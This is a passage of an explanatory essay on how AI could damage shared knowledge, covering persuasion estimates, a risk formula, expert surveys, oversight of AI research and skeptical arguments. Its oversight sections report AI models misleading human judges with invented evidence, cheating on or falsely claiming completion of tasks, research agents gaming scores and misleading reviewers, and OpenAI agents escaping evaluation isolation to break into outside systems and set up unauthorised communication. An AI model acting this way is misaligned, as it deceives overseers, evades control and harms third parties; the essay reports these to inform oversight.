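She estimated the chances that AI would reach three levels of persuasiveness at least a year before it could make and follow general plans lasting months:

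| What the AI could do to about half of the people who use it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Become their most trusted source after a conversation, even though they know it may be lying | 15% |
| Influence their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Become an adviser they trust more than their friends on questions they can't check | 30% |

She called these numbers "very made-up" and expected to change them a lot after more thought.

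The weakest premise in this version is that the damage resists repair. In experiments, most of AI's effect on people's opinions faded within months. Rival groups would also have persuasive AI. Barnes's reply to the first problem was that persuasion doesn't need to be permanent if it makes people come back before it wears off. This could well be true of an AI companion that someone talks to every day, though nobody has tested it over several years. Lasting damage is most plausible in a state that decides which AI systems its citizens can use, because people there can't easily switch to a rival.

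Barnes guessed that persuasion was perhaps ten times less dangerous than the standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. She wasn't sure whether to treat it as a separate threat, as part of the problem of controlling AI, or as one factor in how the world might change.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected less damage. He quotes a prediction by the computer engineer Wei Dai that people will be able to get an AI system to produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Another writer he quotes suggests that taking arguments at face value would then be risky, so people might ignore them and judge speakers by whether they seem friendly. But Kokotajlo thought persuasion tools would improve slowly and defences would improve too. He predicted society would get worse at reasoning together, but not massively worse.

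If he is right, the weakest premise is that AI makes society much worse at finding out what is true. A modest decline in that ability is unlikely to kill a million people by itself or give one ideology permanent control, but it could lead a government to respond to an epidemic a few weeks too late.

### The risk-factor argument

The argument that the damage makes other dangers worse also has three premises:

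1. Some dangers, such as epidemics and wars, could kill a million people or more.
2. To prevent this, people have to recognise the danger, agree on what to do and act in time.
3. AI's damage to shared knowledge makes people worse at one or more of these things.

Covid-19 shows that such dangers exist. It also usually matters whether people recognize a danger, agree on a response and act, but the number of people who have to take part varies. Stopping an epidemic may require most of the population to cooperate, whereas two leaders and their advisers might be able to prevent a nuclear war. Damage to public knowledge would therefore increase the danger from epidemics more than the danger from nuclear war, unless it also affected the leaders.

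The size of the effect also depends on how much a good response could achieve, so poor knowledge does the most harm when a danger is severe but a competent society could contain it. If an asteroid were too large and too close to deflect, even a perfectly informed society couldn't stop it. A mild disease wouldn't kill a million people even if everyone misunderstood it.

The premise that AI weakens the response is the most uncertain, because AI could also improve it. The same chatbot might give millions of people good advice about an epidemic and convince a few thousand that it is a hoax. But the risk-factor argument assumes much less than the direct one, because the damage doesn't have to be permanent or deadly by itself. A government that loses the public's trust for only two years could still face an epidemic during that time.

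The argument can also seem too easy to make, since almost anything that makes people less competent, such as a lack of sleep, is a risk factor for almost every disaster. The important question is how much damage to shared knowledge adds to the total risk.

### Adding up the risk

When the probabilities are small, a simple formula combines the direct route with the dangers that people might fail to handle:

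Total risk ≈ D + Σ(h × f)

D is the chance that the damage to shared knowledge directly causes a catastrophe. For each other danger, h is the chance that it arises, and f is the chance that the response fails and the danger becomes a catastrophe. Σ means adding up the results for all the dangers. The sum is too high because more than one catastrophe could happen, but only slightly if each is unlikely.

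Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dangerous epidemic in the next few decades, and a 20% chance that the response fails if it happens. The epidemic then adds 2% to the total risk. Damage to shared knowledge could increase this in two ways:

| | Chance of the danger (h) | Chance that the response fails (f) | Risk of catastrophe (h × f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| People respond worse | 10% | 30% | 3% |
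| The danger is also more likely | 12% | 30% | 3.6% |

The epidemic might become more likely if, for instance, inspectors relied on an AI system that overlooked safety problems in laboratories. In this example the risk rises by 1.6 percentage points, almost doubling, even though the damage to knowledge would kill nobody on its own.

Suppose AI has already made society much worse at finding out what is true. D is the chance that this damage resists repair, multiplied by the chance that lasting damage kills a million people without a separate danger. The direct route adds more risk than the epidemic only if D is more than 1.6%. D is 1% if both chances are 10%, and 4% if both are 20%. Including dangers other than the epidemic would raise the risk-factor total.

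Nobody has measured any of these numbers, so the formula can't show which route is more important. But there is better evidence for the inputs to the risk-factor calculation. Historians can count how often severe epidemics and wars happen, and refusal of Covid-19 vaccines is a recent example of mistaken beliefs making a response less effective. Estimates of the chance that AI's damage would last and then kill people directly have to rely almost entirely on imagined scenarios. This is a reason to give more weight to the risk-factor argument, but not to treat D as zero.

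### Why the classification matters

If the damage is mainly a risk factor, a government can reduce the risk without repairing shared knowledge. It can stockpile protective equipment, improve ventilation in public buildings and set up secure telephone lines to rival governments. These measures work even when much of the public is confused. But they do nothing to prevent a dictatorship that uses AI to keep its people misinformed. Preventing one requires protecting courts, elections and critics before the government becomes too powerful to remove.

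The number of dangers also affects what is worth doing. Suppose there are five, each with a 2% chance of arising and a 30% chance that the response fails. The total risk is 3%. Halving the chance that one of them arises lowers the total to 2.7%. Repairing shared knowledge enough to cut the chance of a failed response to 20% for all five lowers it to 2%. Halving the chance of every danger would lower it further, to 1.5%, but would probably take five separate programmes. Improving shared knowledge is therefore most valuable when a society faces many dangers, or doesn't know which one will come next.

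The same fault in an AI system can be a direct cause or a risk factor, depending on the situation. If a flattering AI adviser confirms a president's fears and he attacks a neighbour that was only holding a military exercise, the error is a direct cause, because there was no real threat. If the adviser reassures a president about a real invasion force, the error is a risk factor, because it makes an existing danger worse. It is also a risk factor if the adviser encourages a president to make threats that persuade a peaceful neighbour to arm. A careful estimate has to count each possible war only once, either in D or among the other dangers.

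### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own estimates.

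The study's average estimate was a 12.8% chance that false information from AI would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments continued as usual, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 18.1%. If companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the estimate was no higher than 10%. These figures cover only falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread by accident, because the study treated deliberate disinformation as a separate risk.

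Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 21.6% included the loss of consensus reality. Exactly as many included dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

In the study, harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. It equates to only $100,000 for each of a million lives, and false information could cause $100 billion in losses through bad investments without killing anyone. The 12.8% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths, and the published average doesn't show which kind of harm the experts had in mind.

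The experts may also have given high estimates in general. They put at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. The study warns against this conclusion because the risks probably overlap, but the calculation shows how much they would have to overlap for the estimates to be plausible. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter thresholds for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The different thresholds explain some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

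Another reason for caution is that the participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The margin of error doesn't correct for this because it reflects how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, who could all share the same bias.

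The estimates are more useful for comparing risks than for judging how likely any one of them is. Experts put false information among the five most severe of the 24 risks, so their concern isn't limited to weapons and uncontrollable AI. Even this ranking is uncertain, because different experts rated different risks and specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own subject.

The study also didn't ask whether false information would cause a catastrophe directly or make another danger worse, so its estimate can't be used for either D or f. A better survey would count only deaths and ask about each part of the formula separately. Experts could first estimate the chance that an epidemic kills a million people in a society with healthy institutions, and then the chance in one where AI has badly damaged shared knowledge. They could also estimate the chance that such damage kills a million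 people without an epidemic, war or other separate danger. The survey should also ask superforecasters the same questions, to find out how much the answers depend on who gives them.

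## Whether people could still oversee AI

AI increasingly helps produce the reports, test results and answers that people rely on to govern AI. Oversight, people's ability to judge what AI systems do and to correct or stop them, therefore depends partly on the systems being overseen. If AI weakens people's judgement, they also become worse at noticing the damage and at choosing rules to repair it. In terms of the risk formula, AI can make a danger more likely and also make the response more likely to fail.

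People oversee AI at three levels. Users check the answers they get, experts test the models, and the public and its government set the rules. Mistakes can spread between levels because companies train models on users' ratings and governments rely on experts' reports. The problem is less severe where people have a check that doesn't depend on AI, such as a physical measurement or an eyewitness account.

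### Users who check answers

Training a model to win people's approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write computer programs, rewarding answers that people would probably approve. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged whether answers from before and after the training were correct. They had 3 minutes for each question about a text and 10 for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

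| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings from a public chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After training, the question-answering model defended its mistakes with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and the programs became harder to read. The judges spent at least as long on each answer as before, so they hadn't become lazy.

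Suppose people approved 80% of right answers both before and after training. On the questions in the table's first row, they would then have been about 2.0 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one before training, but only about 1.2 times as likely afterward. A company that relied on such approval would see its ratings rise while they became a worse guide to accuracy. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers could be fooled in the same way.

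The experiment used models that are now very old, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. Rewarding models for being right, instead of for winning approval, may be a remedy, because the models Wen and colleagues trained this way misled people far less often. Companies now do much more training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

This hasn't made models reliably honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These tests didn't measure whether anyone believed the models, so they can't show whether the effect that Wen and colleagues found has grown. The 2025 quiz experiment is closer to that question because it measured how people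 responded to AI advice. They followed wrong advice from AI more often than wrong advice from a person, but the AI had been instructed to persuade them.

### AI systems that do AI research

Experts have more time and better tools than users, but they are handing much of their work to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and does none of it fully autonomously.

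Anthropic used Claude to help measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, and arrived at 26%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists. The rise from under 1% is too large to be explained by rounding, but outsiders can't tell how much the 26% would change if people did the rating.

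Human supervision is also less effective when the supervisor has too much to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A company in that position saves the most time by automating the review as well.

AI has also begun to do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten faults in small models, including sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a method, tried it for about half an hour, checked its score on several public tests and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The best methods also reduced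 the faults on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The result is better evidence that AI can search through many ideas cheaply. The AI cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150.

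### Who checks the checkers

AI agents that do research need checking because they sometimes cheat. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods in the study, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same work, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in a few it had tried to mislead the reviewer. The paper recommends none of the 39 methods.

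The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. The agents and the monitor were both Claude, so the monitor might have judged a trick harmless if the agent did. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might. People can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting known examples of cheating. If the monitor catches 170 out of 200, it misses about 15% of that kind of cheating, though it may miss more of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

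Automated monitors already do most of the checking at Anthropic. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's busiest internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks each action beforehand, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

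People couldn't read a billion decisions a month, but they could read far more than 50 transcripts a week. If each flagged transcript took ten minutes, about 420 full-time reviewers could read all 100,000. A much smaller team could read a random sample that included some unflagged transcripts, which, unlike the 50 most urgent cases, could show what the system overlooks.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could go wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They focus on tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding whether good behaviour in an experiment means a model is safe to release. An AI system that learns such tasks from human approval will mostly make mistakes that people don't catch. AI systems with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so their studies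 may be less independent than they seem.

In most sciences, a later experiment or a failed product eventually exposes a mistake. With a sufficiently dangerous AI system, the mistake might come to light only after the company had released it. The problem grows if each model helps to certify its successor. Suppose each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them later. The chance that ten assessments in a row are right is then only about 60%:

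0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Chen and colleagues have already tried a small version of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated safety test to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The experiment succeeded on faults that researchers already knew how to measure, where Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to be safest. The dispute is about how much of safety research depends instead on judgements that no test can settle.

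Human experts also miss things and share assumptions, so AI checkers could still be an improvement if people combined them with different kinds of checks, such as outside review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that a model automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed that Anthropic's argument didn't support its conclusion.

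### What the public can find out

Voters can't inspect AI companies' computers, so public debate depends on what the companies choose to reveal. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

In November 2026 METR published an unusually detailed outside assessment of Anthropic, after about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's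 public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anyone who relied on that report would have been too relaxed about how soon new rules might be needed.

The public can't fully check METR either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The risk of helping other companies speed up is a real difficulty, but a government could deal with it by letting inspectors see everything and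 keeping the details secret.

Companies also judge whether they have crossed the danger thresholds in their own safety policies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own view within weeks. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, which gave it a strong financial interest in the answer.

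Politicians and company heads disagree about what to do about AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for regulation and a slowdown, and that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves. Voters who use a chatbot to decide who is right may be relying on a product made by one of the companies in the dispute.

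The industry also pays for more traditional persuasion. In 2025 investors and executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. AI could make such campaigns more effective, for example by getting more people to sign petitions about an AI bill. Opponents of the industry can use the same tools, but unlike AI companies, they can't change the instructions of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult.

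Trust in AI assistants could push opinion on regulation in either direction. Someone whose assistant has been reliable for a year may see little need for new rules. But people also trust airliners and want the government to inspect them. To test whether assistants influence their users' views on AI regulation, researchers could randomly give people different companies' assistants for several months, and ask before and after whether they support specific measures, such as compulsory outside audits. If each group moved towards the position of the company that made its assistant, that would be strong evidence of such influence.

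### The OpenAI incidents of summer 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI tested how well outsiders can notice and correct a failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI models in a July cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same agents had set up their own unauthorised way to communicate.

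All five steps of correction worked, and fairly quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings. OpenAI also paused some of its training, according to Ghaffary. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models and disclosed six cases.

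But the first public warning came from the victim, a technology company with the skill to detect an attack and good reason to announce it. The investigation was also small. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. That is a better result than METR got at Anthropic in November, but in both cases the company decided whom to let in and what to redact.

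The reporting step failed in Australia. OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June, but the Australian government only found out in September. Until then it couldn't look for damage, warn patients, question OpenAI or use its power over the company to correct the problem.

The difference between the two cases suggests that correction works much better when the victim can detect the problem without the company's help. The comparison may still make correction look more reliable than it is, because both incidents eventually became public and any that neither the company nor the victim noticed are left out.

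METR has since asked for investigations into the cause of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, one reader wanted them to have the same access as American transport accident investigators, with a law to require it if companies refuse. Air crash investigators don't need an airline's permission to examine the wreckage, and the airline can't edit their report.

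Delays also matter more as AI development speeds up. If METR's estimate is roughly right and applies to other companies, a government that hears about an incident three months late has missed about as much progress as six months would have brought at the earlier pace. A law could require companies to tell an affected government within days of discovering an incident. That deadline would start only once the company noticed the incident, so the law would also need to require companies to keep complete records of what their agents do and let outside inspectors search those records.

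## The skeptical case

Several researchers who study misinformation think warnings about AI and shared knowledge are exaggerated. They argue that few people see the falsehoods AI can produce, and that the harm experts predicted for recent elections didn't happen. Other critics point out that AI also corrects false beliefs, or blame politics more than AI for society's trouble with the truth. If AI does little harm, that would undermine the whole case for concern. Much of the case could still hold if politics does more harm than AI.

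### Demand for falsehood

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a larger supply of misinformation matters only if people want more than they can already find. False stories are free and easy to make, and most go unnoticed. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and see very little misinformation. The minority who see a lot seek it out, and they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online across the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

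Better fakes may not change much, because people judge a video partly by who shares it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC has far more influence than a polished one shared by an ordinary user. They also cite a field experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

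AI can make reliable news more appealing too. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that misinformation would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much appeal as reliable content to outweigh this benefit, because people see so much more reliable content. Suppose someone sees 50 reliable reports for every misleading one. If AI makes the reliable reports 1% more convincing, it would have to make the misleading one 50% more convincing to cancel the benefit.

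This calculation treats all reports as equally important, but the harm from one false report that puts someone off a vaccine may outweigh the benefit of 50 accurate reports about sport. It also averages over everyone, although a minority of people see a lot of misinformation, and a minority can be large enough to keep a disease spreading.

A bigger weakness is that the argument applies much better to posts and advertisements, which compete for attention, than to chatbots, which people choose to consult. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of AI forming relationships with people on a large scale because it was still speculative. Since then chatbots have become an ordinary source of information. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race and about two in five had already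 received election details from an AI search summary, though only 1% of survey respondents called AI their most credible source of election information. Political groups have begun studying which sources chatbots cite so they can influence the answers.

Several of AI's possible harms also don't depend on people wanting falsehoods. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a cluster of liver failures wants the truth, but she can still get a flattering answer, or the same wrong answer as every other doctor.

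Some of the skeptics' evidence supports a different worry. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. This skepticism protects them from propaganda, but it could lead them to ignore a true warning in an epidemic.

### Elections in 2024

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many experts expected AI fakes to cause chaos. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though it lacked good data on how AI-generated content affects voters.

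The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections in 2024. Half involved no intent to deceive, and for the rest, they concluded that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay argue that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more than AI did.

### The American midterms of November 2026

The warnings returned before the next big American election, and a month before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election".

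The midterms were a harder test, because campaigns used AI far more. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 ads made with AI. Their sponsors spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. The count is a minimum, because researchers find these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that only 27% of the ads they had found by mid-October carried a disclaimer.

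KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money behind such advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Two of the advertisements attacked Democratic candidates who won. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11", and the other showed James Talarico, a candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible. A Democratic strategist thought such advertisements failed partly because they were absurd, and a voter in Texas remembered only thinking that they were clearly fake.

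Fake accounts had trouble finding an audience. UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) describes an analysis of about 274,000 posts on four platforms by Cyabra, a social media monitoring company. About one in nine posts about the six races it studied looked inauthentic, but real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. An Iranian operation got further by going through real news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operation used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran, not the midterms.

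Public trust in the vote also recovered quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026) reports polls from before and after the election:

| | Expected a free and fair vote | Thought afterwards that it had been |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 49% | 66% |
| Democrats | 55% | 93% |
| Independents | 43% | 66% |
| Republicans | 55% | 46% |

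After the 2026 midterms, 63% of people who voted for Republican House candidates said the elections had been run at least somewhat well, even though their party lost, according to Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026). Democrats had reason to be pleased with an election they won, but many had also feared that the federal government would interfere at the polls, and they changed their minds when it didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans can no longer agree on basic facts.

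### How much a quiet election proves

Nobody knows how the midterms would have gone without AI. The Republicans might have lost by a little more, or by a little less if the fakes annoyed voters. A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point would be hard to see in a landslide. Also, most of the advertisements were ordinary commercials made with new tools, while the largest effects in persuasion experiments came from conversations.

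How much two quiet elections should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is seriously damaging shared knowledge, and that a major election has a 2% chance of visible disruption by AI even if it isn't. If she expected serious damage to disrupt 80% of major elections, two quiet ones multiply her odds by about 0.04:

(0.20 / 0.98)² ≈ 0.04

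Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has seriously damaged shared knowledge. She expects such damage to disrupt 80% of elections, and expects 2% to be disrupted without it. After two elections without disruption, her estimate should fall to about 4%. If she expected serious damage to disrupt only 20% of elections, the odds would be multiplied by (0.80 / 0.98)², or about 0.67, and her estimate would fall only to 40%. The elections of 2024 and 2026 are therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but weak evidence against a slow decline.

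Communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't capture. The technology will also improve. Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told KPBS he expects that by 2028 voters won't be able to tell AI advertisements from real footage, and that campaigns will target these advertisements at individuals based on their online behaviour. But people made similar predictions before 2024, and personalising messages has added little to their effect in experiments so far.

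### AI that corrects false beliefs

AI can also talk people out of falsehoods. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated with it. The conversations about the theory reduced belief by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64. The effect had not faded after two months, unlike most of AI's effect on political opinions.

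The AI did not simply make people doubt everything. Simon and Altay note that it didn't reduce belief in true conspiracies, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. They also cite later experiments in which AI reduced worries about the HPV vaccine, made attitudes to climate policy more favourable and reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants. These results are encouraging, but the experiments apply the method to new subjects and don't directly replicate the original result.

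Ordinary chatbots also seem to resist familiar falsehoods. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed, who worked on the tests, reports that the chatbots consistently disputed the claims.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI's effect on people's reasoning will probably be positive overall. AI could check facts and arguments, and AI systems could earn trust through a long record of accurate forecasts. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter adds that finding things out is mostly a matter of checking where claims came from and whether the evidence supports them, and that AI makes this much easier even if it never has an original idea.

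The skills that let AI correct false beliefs can also let it create them, as when an AI adviser talked quiz takers into wrong answers. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI can pick out true facts to support a dubious conclusion. They also expect many conspiracy theorists to distrust chatbots, just as those people already distrust Wikipedia. If lack of demand limits the spread of AI's falsehoods, it should also limit the spread of its corrections, so a skeptic can't assume corrections will easily reach the people who need them most.

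AI is also much worse at judging new evidence than old rumours. In the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Models learn from text that has debunked a rumour about voting machines many times, but that text doesn't cover a video from this morning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse envision AI compressing a century of progress into a decade. More pessimistic critics fear that this could cause an "epistemic collapse", in which people lose any shared way of deciding what is true. Fact-checking works best when people who disagree still accept the same kinds of evidence, and a forecasting system needs time to build a track record. During such rapid change, many people might accept whatever AI told them or reject all of it. These problems are a good reason to doubt that the benefits would arrive in time. But the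 argument assumes faster change than any society has experienced, so it is at least as speculative as the optimistic case.

AI could improve shared knowledge on average and still leave society more exposed to disaster. Suppose it persuades five million hesitant people to take a vaccine and one million to refuse it, leaving society better prepared for an epidemic. If it also wrongly convinces one president that a neighbouring country is about to attack, and the president starts a war, the improvement in public health may not make up for the harm.

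### Political causes

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks AI is doing great damage but isn't the original problem. In *The actual epistemic crisis*, Doctorow (2026) calls AI's assault on reality "an opportunistic infection", an illness that takes hold when the immune system is already weak.

Doctorow points out that nobody can personally check the brakes in their car, the steel in their roof and the safety of their lunch, so people rely on public agencies that collect evidence, debate it openly and make rules. Someone who can't judge a vaccine can still see whether the agency that approved it is full of former drug company executives. He argues that companies captured these agencies long before chatbots existed, and that scandals such as the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin gave people good reason to stop trusting them. Fraud is also easier when legitimate institutions behave badly. A scammer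 posing as a bank can fool people over the phone because real banks also call customers and demand personal details.

Polls on American elections fit this explanation. Texas Public Radio's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that 22% of Republicans were confident in the national vote count after Trump's defeat in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. The figure was over 80% after he won in 2024, and 52% after the party's losses in 2026. Different organisations ran the polls, but that can't easily explain such large swings. *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (Gotta, 2026) lists the main sources of distrust before the midterms as redistricting, threats of immigration agents at polling places and Trump's repeated claims of fraud.

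But AI's damage to shared knowledge is most dangerous where people already distrust institutions. Suppose a society with trusted agencies and no damage from AI has a 20% chance of failing to respond properly to an epidemic. Distrust of the agencies alone would raise this to 25%, and AI's damage alone would raise it to 22%. The two together would raise it to 35%, because people who distrust officials turn to unreliable chatbots. Of the 15-point increase, repairing the agencies would remove 13 points and removing AI's damage would remove 10. Since either remedy would prevent most of the increase, it makes little sense to call only distrust or only AI the real cause.

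If the two effects added together, the chance of failure would be 27%, and the agencies would deserve most of the attention. The more AI and weak institutions reinforce each other, the weaker Doctorow's objection is, but nobody has measured how much they do. His remedy is worth pursuing either way, because governments also need honest experts to regulate AI.

### Claims that are hard to refute

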